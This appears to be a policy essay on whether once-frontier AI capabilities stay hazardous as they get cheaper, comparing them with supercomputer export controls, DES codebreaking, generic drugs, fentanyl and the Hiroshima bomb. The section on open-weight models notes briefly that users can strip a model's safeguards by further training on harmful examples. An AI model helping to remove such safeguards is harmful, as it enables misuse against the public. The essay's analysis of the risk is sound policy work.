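# Does Past-Frontier AI Stay Dangerous as It Gets Cheap? Comparisons with Old Supercomputers and Fission Bombs

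## What happens when a dangerous ability becomes cheap

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which its developer runs a very large number of calculations over text, images or other data to set the model's internal numbers. The most capable models at a given time make up the frontier. A few companies build them, and staying at the frontier costs those companies more every year. Any fixed level of ability, however, gets cheaper over time. Once somebody has built a model that can pass a certain exam or write a certain kind of program, later developers can match it for less, and after some years almost anyone can have the same ability. The trailing edge is AI ability that was once at the frontier and is now cheap or free.

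Some of these abilities are dangerous, such as hacking and helping people make biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and watch for abuse, but nobody can do this once the same ability has reached the trailing edge. By then the ability may do little harm, because defences and everybody else's tools have improved, or it may be as harmful as on the day it appeared and available to far more people.

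The quantity at issue is hazard, meaning the harm one should expect from a capability, given who can use it and what defences exist. A model's abilities can stay exactly the same while its hazard rises or falls, since users and defences both change around it. (Definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues call any event or activity that could cause harm a hazard, and keep "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The sense above is nearer to their risk.)

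### Why the best costs more and the same costs less

Training with more computing resources, or compute, has so far given better models fairly reliably, so companies that want the best model keep buying more. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research group updated in November 2026, the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold. Since 2023 AI chips have given about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so five times the compute costs about 3.4 times as much, which is close to the estimated growth in training cost.

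OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the main theoretical treatment of the subject. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Total spending has grown faster still. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

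The price of a fixed level of ability falls for two reasons. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations; for AI chips, performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations. "Algorithms" here includes better ways of arranging a model's calculations, better training data, and techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating the outputs of a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 models, that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In one case from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier,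 but used around a fifth of the training compute.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the fall with image classification, the task of sorting photographs by what they show. The test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the bar is 93% accuracy. Their prices come from the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). Training a classifier to that standard cost $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.59 in 2021. (The Stanford AI Index gives the fall as a factor of 223, which is what comes out if one rounds the later price to $5. The unrounded prices give about 242.)

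That is close to a fourfold fall every year for four years, and we can roughly estimate how much each of the two causes contributed. Chips that double in performance per dollar every two years contribute a factor of 4 over the period. Algorithmic progress on ImageNet halved the compute requirement about every nine months, which contributes a factor of 2 to the power 48/9, or about 40, over 48 months. Together these give a 160-fold fall, compared with the actual 240-fold fall. The remainder may come from chips that specialise in this sort of arithmetic, which in some cases added up to a further tenfold. But the range for the nine-month halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, so the difference may not mean much. Most of the fall came from algorithms and would have happened even if chips had not improved.

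Large language models matter more here than image classifiers, which are small and harmless. If the computing needed for a fixed result halves every 8.4 months and chips deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year, the price of that result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that took $100 million to train would take about $25 million a year later, $1.6 million after three years and $100,000 after five. The last figure should not be taken literally, since a follower also needs skilled people and data, and past rates may not last. The price of matching GPT-3 fell a little more slowly. Two years after its release, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

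### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues put both movements into one small model. Let *i* be the money somebody invests in training compute and *p* the performance of the AI model that results. Hardware turns money into compute, through a function *H*, and algorithms turn compute into performance, through a function *A*, so that

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time. The access effect is that the investment needed to reach a fixed performance *p* shrinks, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed investment *i* buys more performance, for the richest company as much as for a hobbyist. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which developed them for data instead of compute.

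Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors with fixed compute budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and a private individual. A capability X appears once performance passes a certain level, which at first none of them can reach. After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor can reach X. The company can after a second round and the individual after a third, by which time the large investor has gone well beyond X. X spreads this way even if nothing leaks and the leaders share nothing. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe the short time before others can reproduce X as a critical period.

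These assumptions are too simple, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Leaders have raised their budgets much faster than everyone else, and they increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, which also widens their lead. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. The lead narrows when performance nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and since more spending barely improves on that, everyone else catches up. The leaders could therefore pull further ahead overall while everyone else's AI becomes steadily more capable.

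### Aiming at the frontier or at a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target cares about the best current systems, for instance because it wants to know how fast they are advancing or to limit how many countries can build them. These systems need huge computing clusters, which are hard to hide. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Such an ability may be extremely expensive when it first appears, but it later stops requiring a large cluster. Toner argues that export controls on advanced chips are therefore useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce how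 many actors can assemble hundreds of thousands.

Misuse by criminals and terrorists belongs with the fixed capabilities because these attackers do not need a better model than anyone else has. A trading firm gains from a model mainly if it beats its rivals' models, so last year's best model may be worth little to it. Someone who wants to poison a city's water needs only enough help to succeed, and a model's help does not get worse when better models exist.

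One objection, which Toner takes up in a footnote, is that defenders can use frontier models too. An attacker with an older model may therefore face better defences every year, and the danger may depend on the gap between the two. Toner agrees that using frontier models for defence works to some extent in some cases, but treats it as only one part of a wider effort to build defences before an ability spreads, during what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Much of the disagreement about cheap AI is about how far the objection holds for a given kind of attack.

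### Three ways to get an old capability

The arithmetic above is for training a model from scratch, where followers have a further advantage because they can skip much of the exploration. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of the models it released; most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the total. Even so, training anything near the frontier remains a project for companies and states.

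Downloading a model is far cheaper. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Developers cannot recall weights they have published or monitor how people use them. Users can also remove the safeguards, for example with a little more training on harmful examples. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same result, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

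The access effect describes newcomers who each pay for their own training, but with open weights one developer pays once and everyone else can download the result. The falling cost of training therefore sets a rough upper limit on how long an ability stays scarce.

Renting means sending requests over the internet to a model on somebody else's computers and paying for each use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked these prices from April 2024 to November 2025 on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and did more computing on each question. Training costs follow the same pattern. Renting leaves a developer some control, since it can refuse requests or close an account, but only while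 it is the sole host. Any company with enough chips can rent out an open-weight model on its own terms.

### A supercomputer or a bomb

The comparison with old supercomputers is reassuring. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of their fastest computers, partly for fear that a rival would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. These machines filled rooms and cost millions of dollars. An ordinary phone now does far more arithmetic per second, and billions of people own one, but very few of those phones worry anyone. A phone can do every calculation that once worried export officials, but the codes and computers it would be used against have changed too.

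A simple fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium, makes the alarming one. The weapon that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 is primitive beside anything in a modern arsenal, and this is no comfort at all. Over the same streets, with the same number of people in them, it would kill about as many as it did then. A better bomb in somebody else's hands does nothing to shrink the blast. (It may deter a government from attacking, which is a different matter and may not work on a terrorist.)

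Fission bombs are an imperfect comparison for AI because they never became cheap. Toner asks the reader to imagine that they had, with a bomb requiring less uranium and a lower degree of enrichment each year. Tracking large stocks of uranium would work at first, but eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would fall under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Different AI abilities may fit different comparisons. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the strongest models could find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They are much less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

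## Old supercomputers and generic drugs: which dangers faded and which did not

Since the 1980s the US government has restricted exports of computers above a speed threshold. Officials could not know what every foreign buyer would do with a machine, so they used speed as a rough stand-in for danger. A company could sell a slower machine almost anywhere, but it needed a licence to sell a faster one, and the buyer might have to accept conditions such as 24-hour surveillance of the computer. Officials raised the threshold repeatedly, so its history shows which levels of computing they had stopped trying to keep from other countries.

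### How fast was too fast

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how those controls broke down. Because factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, the Commerce Department stopped controlling the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985. Supercomputers were easier to watch because only a few American and Japanese companies made them. The two governments agreed in 1984 to control sales jointly, at first by listing the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second).

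MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from a machine's hardware as the most arithmetic it could do in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. It was a poor guide to how well a machine would do any particular job. The table follows the threshold from 1991, using figures from Goodman and colleagues and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress. From 1995 the figures are for a middle group of countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where officials saw some risk of military use. Until 2000 a lower limit applied to military buyers in these countries.

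| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1993 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is nearly a thousandfold rise in eleven years, or a doubling about every 13 months. The comparison is rough because the first two figures applied to a wider set of buyers. In 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

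By then the unit itself, MTOPS, was a poor measure of scientific computing power. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced it, MTOPS counted the short, low-precision operations that cheap chips could now do in bulk for multimedia, and so overstated the scientific power of those chips by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 for everything else. The bureau set the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A cluster of ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second before its maker needed a licence, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion.

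In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the number again, from 29 to 70, following a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate such controls. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that large but ordinary servers, of the sort banks and hospitals use for their databases, were getting close to 29. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the rise only kept pace with improvements in the machines.

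### When a control makes sense

These rises are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the 2002 increase, since a popular server with 32 of them reached exactly 190,000 MTOPS. One reason for the 2006 increase was that clusters China had built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. In both cases officials were responding to what buyers could get anyway, and they didn't have to decide that the computing had become harmless.

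Goodman and colleagues tried to give the decision a firmer basis by setting out three conditions under which a control makes sense. Some problem of great importance to national security must need a fast computer. A hostile country must have the scientists and industry to use the answer. The machines must also be controllable, which in practice meant that they were large, expensive and few, and that the manufacturer knew where each one was. A control would have no purpose without the first two conditions, and it would not work if people could buy a fast computer anywhere.

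Goodman and colleagues turned these conditions into a range of possible thresholds. The floor was the power of the best machine that governments could no longer keep track of, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The ceiling was the least demanding military use above that floor. A group of uses in weapons research and development began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group in military operations, including weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 would therefore have satisfied all the conditions, but only briefly, because they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, past the lower edge of the weapons research group.

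The Clinton administration based much of its 1996 policy on this study. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Stanford team had offered no evidence or analysis for calling machines uncontrollable. The team listed factors such as size, ease of upgrading and the number of units sold, but gave only vague cut-offs for them. For example, it said that tracking might become difficult at 200 units, or at several thousand. The team also had not examined what particular countries could do with faster computers, which was part of its assignment. The principal author said that the US government did not collect the data. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level that the study called uncontrollable.

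The policy quickly had effects. Export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over those shipments and was fined $8.5 million. GAO also found that American firms and their subsidiaries still dominated foreign sales, so a country such as China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from any supplier without restrictions. On this evidence, the controls might have stayed effective a few years longer than the Stanford team thought.

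They probably would not have held much longer than that. In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, published a successor study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Fast computers had many military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue effectively, and that depended on machines governments could still control. When the study came out, the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) noted that sellers were offering new and used machines by mail order. Two years later GAO itself judged the system ineffective, because a country could link many weaker computers together.

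### Uses that aged and one that did not

To find the ceiling, Goodman and colleagues had to ask engineers for the weakest computer on which they could do a given job. Engineers were not used to this question, since most want a faster machine than the one they have, so their answers were somewhat subjective. The answers were also often surprisingly low. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft around 1980 on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff estimated that a 0.8 MTOPS machine would have been just enough.

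The minimum computing power needed for a given job also tends to fall over time as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, and it occurs in aircraft design. Meanwhile, engineers who get a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem, which is the performance effect.

By these measures, ordinary desktops passed several military milestones long ago. McLoughlin and Fergusson, drawing on the Stanford work, list 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS for designing a joint strike aircraft and 10,457 to 21,125 MTOPS for simulating a nuclear blast. Even the slower desktops of 2004 had reached the top of the first range, and the fastest had just entered the second. No wave of new strike aircraft followed. Building one also requires advanced materials and the factories to work them, which Goodman and colleagues considered bigger obstacles to stealth aircraft than computing.

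Cheap access to old military computing also did little harm because many of its uses helped only whoever was ahead. The shape of a stealth aircraft depends on the radar it has to evade. Lockheed's engineers gave the F-117A flat facets to suit one range of radar frequencies, while the later B-2 bomber, built to evade a different range, has smooth curves. Repeating the F-117A calculations on a phone today would produce an aircraft shaped to evade the radars of about 1980, and a Serbian missile crew had already shot down an F-117A in 1999. Similarly, a military weather forecast good enough to plan a landing in 1995 is just as accurate now, but it gives no advantage over an enemy who has the same forecast.

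Designing a first nuclear weapon is different because it takes a fixed amount of computing and the target does not improve. For decades people justified export controls by saying that nuclear design needed enormous computing power. Goodman and colleagues write that this belief "is not and never was true". The designers of the first American weapons had mechanical calculators, and a personal computer of the 1990s far surpassed anything available to them. In a companion report to its criticism of the Stanford study, GAO cites a 1998 Energy Department finding that a new nuclear state would probably be able to make only rudimentary weapons of fairly simple design, and that personal computers are adequate for those.

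Faster computers help a country that already has the bomb build a better one, but mainly when it has data from nuclear tests. Goodman and colleagues judged that second-generation designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, and that without test data even the fastest computer of 1995 would probably not be enough. The Energy Department thought that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their underground tests of May 1998, because the tests gave them measurements to use in simulations. It expected faster computers to help China most, particularly if a test ban made simulation the only way to improve its weapons.

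The simplest nuclear design is therefore as dangerous as it ever was. Any government that wanted to do the necessary calculations could do them in 1945, and billions of people now carry devices with far more computing power than they require. The supply of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that such a weapon needs, limited the spread of the bomb. If computing had been the only barrier, the Commerce Department's decision to lift export controls on the PC-XT in January 1985 would have removed it for the whole world.

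When GAO asked for comments, the Commerce Department said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. But the Defense Department listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare and credited it with making weapons cheaper and more effective. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Defense Department was describing what the fastest machines did for the country that had them. Older machines could still be of little use to anyone else.

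### Breaking a code by trying every key

Codebreaking was the other traditional reason for controlling fast computers. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros). An attacker who knows the method but not the key can use exhaustive search, trying every possible key until one produces readable text. A thousand computers can each try a thousandth of the keys without communicating, so Goodman and colleagues concluded in 1995 that codebreaking could no longer justify a limit on single machines.

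The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected then that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key within a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000, with some 1,800 specially made chips that together tried about 90 billion keys per second. At that speed, trying every key takes a little over nine days. By luck, the machine found the right one after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of them.

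Goodman and colleagues point out that a message deciphered too late may be worthless, and they give breaking DES within 24 hours as an example requirement. Ten copies of the 1998 machine would have met that deadline with a little time to spare, for at most $2.5 million. A small state or a fairly large criminal gang could have afforded that.

The replacement is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the United States adopted in 2001. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, so trying every key takes 2^72 (about 4.7 billion trillion) times as much work as it does with 56-bit keys. The 1998 machine would need about 10^20 years to do this. A billion such machines together would need about 120 billion years, nearly nine times the age of the universe.

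Each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work, offsetting one doubling in computer speed. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the 72 extra bits will offset 144 years of progress. The longer key adds little work for the user. AES even runs faster than DES in ordinary software, because its designers had modern processors in mind. Going from 128 to 256 bits raises the number of rounds of scrambling from 10 to 14, so the user does 40% more work, while trying all the keys takes 2^128 times as much.

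Defenders are protected only if they switch ciphers, and they were slow to do so. The US standards agency did not withdraw DES until 2005, seven years after the machine broke it, and Triple DES, a stopgap that applies the old cipher three times, remained approved until the end of 2023. Switching also protects only new messages. A spy agency that stored DES traffic in 1990 can now read it at trivial cost, though the contents may no longer matter.

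### Is cryptography a better comparison for AI?

One argument is that AI has more in common with cryptography than with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and a lot of electricity every time, even when the process is well understood. Ciphers and AI models are software, which is expensive to develop but nearly free to copy. They are also commercially useful, and enthusiasts in both fields publish their work on principle, which makes a government monopoly hard to keep.

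The US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography for about thirty years after the Second World War. Codebreaking equipment was expensive (one US Navy machine cost about $50,000 in 1943, or roughly $1 million today), and secret agencies did most of the research. In the late 1970s academic researchers developed and published public-key methods, including RSA, which let two people communicate securely without first meeting to share a secret key. Personal computers were too slow to make much use of these methods until about 1990. Once they were fast enough, private encryption software spread over the internet, and by 2000 the government had largely given up trying to restrict its export.

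Encryption is a good example of a fixed capability becoming cheap, and export rules on software proved much harder to enforce than those on supercomputers. Most people would say this turned out well, since the same encryption now protects bank payments and private messages.

The cryptography comparison is much less helpful for predicting whether cheap AI will also turn out well. Cheap computing helped codemakers more than codebreakers, but only because longer keys take so little extra computation to use. If a cipher's users had needed to double their own work to double the attacker's, faster computers would have helped both sides equally, and whoever had the bigger budget would have won. If the defender's work had grown faster than the attacker's, the academics who published their methods in the 1970s might now look reckless. Anyone who applies the comparison to an AI ability therefore has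 to identify a defense that, like a longer key, adds much more work for the attacker than for the defender, and a city under attack has no such defense.

Even within cryptography, a longer key protects only against exhaustive search. It may help little if somebody finds a mathematical shortcut that avoids trying most of the keys, and AI is becoming good at mathematics. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the warning a day later, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He said it was separate from a theoretical quantum-computer attack on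 the standards meant to replace today's encryption, an attack Anthropic had published that Monday. He declined to name the affected algorithms or to say whether the new threat also involves quantum computers.

Officials and outside experts have urged people to stay calm but act quickly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but said it was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt newer algorithms quickly. The NCSC also called for an urgent move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning ciphers and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

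Since neither government has published the discovery, outsiders cannot tell how bad it is. If it only makes a search somewhat faster, longer keys may be enough. If it exposes a flaw in a method, users will have to replace the method, which is slower and may mean changing equipment as well as software. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), an advisory post, warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Agility means building systems so that their owners can swap algorithms without rebuilding them. It took about seven years to retire DES after a public demonstration that it was broken, and a response that slow would be inadequate if AI made new shortcuts common.

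### Generic drugs keep their full effect

A drug's active ingredient stays the same when the drug becomes cheap. Once the patent runs out, other companies may sell copies, called generics. For US approval, a generic must contain the same active ingredient at the same strength, and its maker must show that it reaches the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the original. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 2,070 such comparisons submitted between 1996 and 2007 and found an average difference of about 4%.

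The FDA has found that a generic drug is priced about 39% below the original when only one company makes it, and more than 95% below when six or more compete. The generic has the same effect as the original, and it still does after better drugs arrive. Generic lovastatin, for example, lowers cholesterol as much as the branded pill did when it was approved in 1987, even though doctors now have stronger drugs.

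Antibiotics are an exception, because bacteria evolve. Penicillin is the same molecule it was in the 1940s, but by 1948 more than half of the staphylococcus samples at one London hospital resisted it. Penicillin's target changed, much as codes changed, though nobody planned the change in bacteria. Human cholesterol metabolism has not evolved to resist lovastatin and will not within any period that matters here.

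A generic drug keeps its full strength, but it is safe to sell cheaply because the molecule was carefully screened while it was still expensive. About nine in ten candidate drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they do harm or do not work. If a company withdraws a drug for safety reasons, the FDA refuses to approve copies of it. Doctors and pharmacists control access to the riskier drugs that remain, and inspectors visit the factories. By the time the price collapses, most of the dangerous candidates are gone. Lower prices then make a screened drug more widely available within a regulated system, and they would be much less welcome without the screening.

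### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is an old drug that is also made and sold outside this system. Paul Janssen's company developed it around 1960, the FDA approved it in 1968, and its patents expired decades ago. It is an opioid painkiller, like morphine, but about 100 times as potent by weight. Opioids kill mainly by stopping people from breathing. Hospitals use fentanyl every day in surgery, where an anaesthetist measures the dose and watches the patient's breathing. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) considers two milligrams, which would fit on the tip of a pencil, potentially lethal for somebody without tolerance to opioids.

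Illicit fentanyl caused occasional local outbreaks before it became a national problem. Between April 2005 and March 2007, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified 1,013 deaths linked to the drug, concentrated around cities such as Chicago, Detroit and Philadelphia. Investigators traced much of the supply to one laboratory in Mexico. Mexican authorities closed it in 2006, and the outbreak faded. The wave that started in 2013 did not fade in the same way because it had many producers, first in China and later in Mexico. Fentanyl's potency also helped smugglers, since a small package holds many doses.

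The CDC counts these deaths under "synthetic opioids other than methadone", a category that consists mostly of illicit fentanyl.

| Year | US deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,105 |
| 2014 | 5,544 |
| 2015 | 9,580 |
| 2016 | 19,413 |
| 2017 | 28,466 |
| 2018 | 31,335 |
| 2019 | 36,359 |
| 2020 | 56,516 |
| 2021 | 70,601 |
| 2022 | 73,838 |
| 2023 | 72,776 |
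| 2024 | about 48,000 |

Half a century after the drug's invention, deaths rose nearly 24-fold in nine years. They then fell by about a third in 2024, and the decline seems to have continued. The CDC's provisional count of overdose deaths from all drugs was about 73,000 for the year to August 2025, about 21% lower than the year before.

Fentanyl was no more dangerous in itself in 2013 than before, but people were making it cheaply outside the regulated system and selling it, often mixed into heroin or pressed into counterfeit pills, to buyers who did not know the dose. Pharmaceutical companies had developed many other painkillers in the intervening decades, but these did not make the same dose of fentanyl any safer.

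The antidote naloxone attaches to the same brain receptors as opioids and pushes them off, which usually restores breathing within two or three minutes. It works on all opioids because they all act through these receptors, so its makers did not need to anticipate fentanyl. The FDA approved naloxone in 1971, three years after fentanyl, but deaths climbed to more than 70,000 a year.

The difficulty was getting naloxone to people in time. Somebody who has stopped breathing cannot give themselves the drug, so someone nearby has to recognise the overdose, have a dose and use it within minutes. For years most naloxone was injectable and kept in hospitals and ambulances. The FDA approved a ready-to-use nasal spray in 2015 and allowed sales without a prescription in 2023, but many people still take drugs alone. Naloxone can also wear off before the fentanyl does, and it has no effect on the animal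 sedatives that dealers now often add.

Wider access to naloxone very likely saved lives, but it is hard to say how much of the recent fall in overdose deaths it explains. More people have also been treated with medicines such as buprenorphine, which reduces cravings. The DEA reported that the average purity of the fentanyl powder it seized fell from 19.5% in 2023 to about 11% in 2024. Deaths fell in Canada too, which suggests a shared cause, such as a shortage of fentanyl ingredients. Deaths may also have fallen because many of the people at greatest risk had already died.

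Fentanyl is only a loose comparison for deliberate attacks such as poisoning or terrorism, because most of its victims chose to take a drug, one at a time, from sellers who did not want to lose customers. But it does show that a good, cheap antidote, already more than forty years old when the wave of fentanyl deaths began, can fail to prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths when the people who need it do not have it at hand.

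## Fission bombs: still lethal, but not cheap

### What a 1945 weapon would do today

The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 15 kilotons. The one dropped on Nagasaki three days later released about 21 kilotons. American investigators put the deaths in Hiroshima at roughly 70,000. The city's later estimate is about 140,000 by the end of 1945, out of some 350,000 people in the city. Estimates for Nagasaki run from about 40,000 to more than 70,000. The ranges are wide because nobody knew exactly how many soldiers and forced labourers were in either city, and because many people died weeks or months later.

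The blast of such a bomb knocks down buildings, its heat burns exposed skin and starts fires over several square kilometres, and its radiation goes on killing people for weeks. Protection and treatment have improved a little since 1945. Concrete buildings withstand the blast better than Hiroshima's wooden houses did, and doctors can now save people whose burns or radiation doses would have killed them then. But the United States has only about 2,000 beds in burn centres, and the Hiroshima bomb killed or injured about nine in ten of the city's doctors and nurses. Many cities are also larger and denser than Hiroshima was. The same explosion over the centre of such a city today would probably still kill tens of thousands of people, and quite possibly more than died in Hiroshima.

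Later bombs are far more powerful, but they do little to make small ones obsolete. The area damaged by a blast grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy released. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, released 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Its blast could wreck an area only about 100 times as large, and if it exploded over most cities, much of that area would be countryside.

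Nobody has found a cheap defence either. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the missile shield planned by the Trump administration. North Korea is already testing missiles that can manoeuvre to evade such systems, and a shield would not stop a bomb in a truck or a ship's hold.

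### What a small arsenal buys

North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, first tested a nuclear device in 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Those 60 are about one in every 200 warheads in the world. In August 2026 President Donald Trump put the number at 57, and South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, put it at 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

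Nobody seems to think the exact number matters much. Park and Kidron (2026) write in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* that a preemptive strike on North Korea is now "hardly thinkable" because it would almost certainly provoke a nuclear response. Iran had no bomb, and in 2026 the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets there on the first day of a war. Even then the Iranian government survived. Bennett (2026) points out in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that Washington threatens to end the North Korean regime if it ever uses a nuclear weapon, but that American forces could not end the regime in Tehran and would have worse intelligence in North Korea, whose law calls for automatic nuclear launch if its command is in danger.

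But part of North Korea's protection is older than its bomb. In June 1994, when its nuclear programme was in its early stages, the Clinton administration planned to strike the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. According to Park and Kidron, South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with the American ambassador and then with Clinton to call off the strike, because a war would kill countless people and ruin the South's economy. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and that alone had deterred the South. So the bomb is not the only thing that has protected North Korea since 2006.

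The bomb has made the North Korean regime's position much harder to reverse. Feng (2026) argues in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* that Kim Jong Un is in a far stronger position than when his talks with Trump collapsed in 2019, and that another meeting would probably require the United States to accept his weapons. In late November 2026, Kim visited plants that make nuclear material and called for more bombs, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). His arsenal now includes long-range missiles, but in the first years after 2006 it consisted of a few crude devices, and nobody attacked the country then either.

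### The Nth Country Experiment

If a few crude bombs can do so much for a poor country, one would expect many more countries to have them, and American officials did expect this. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever countries came next. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

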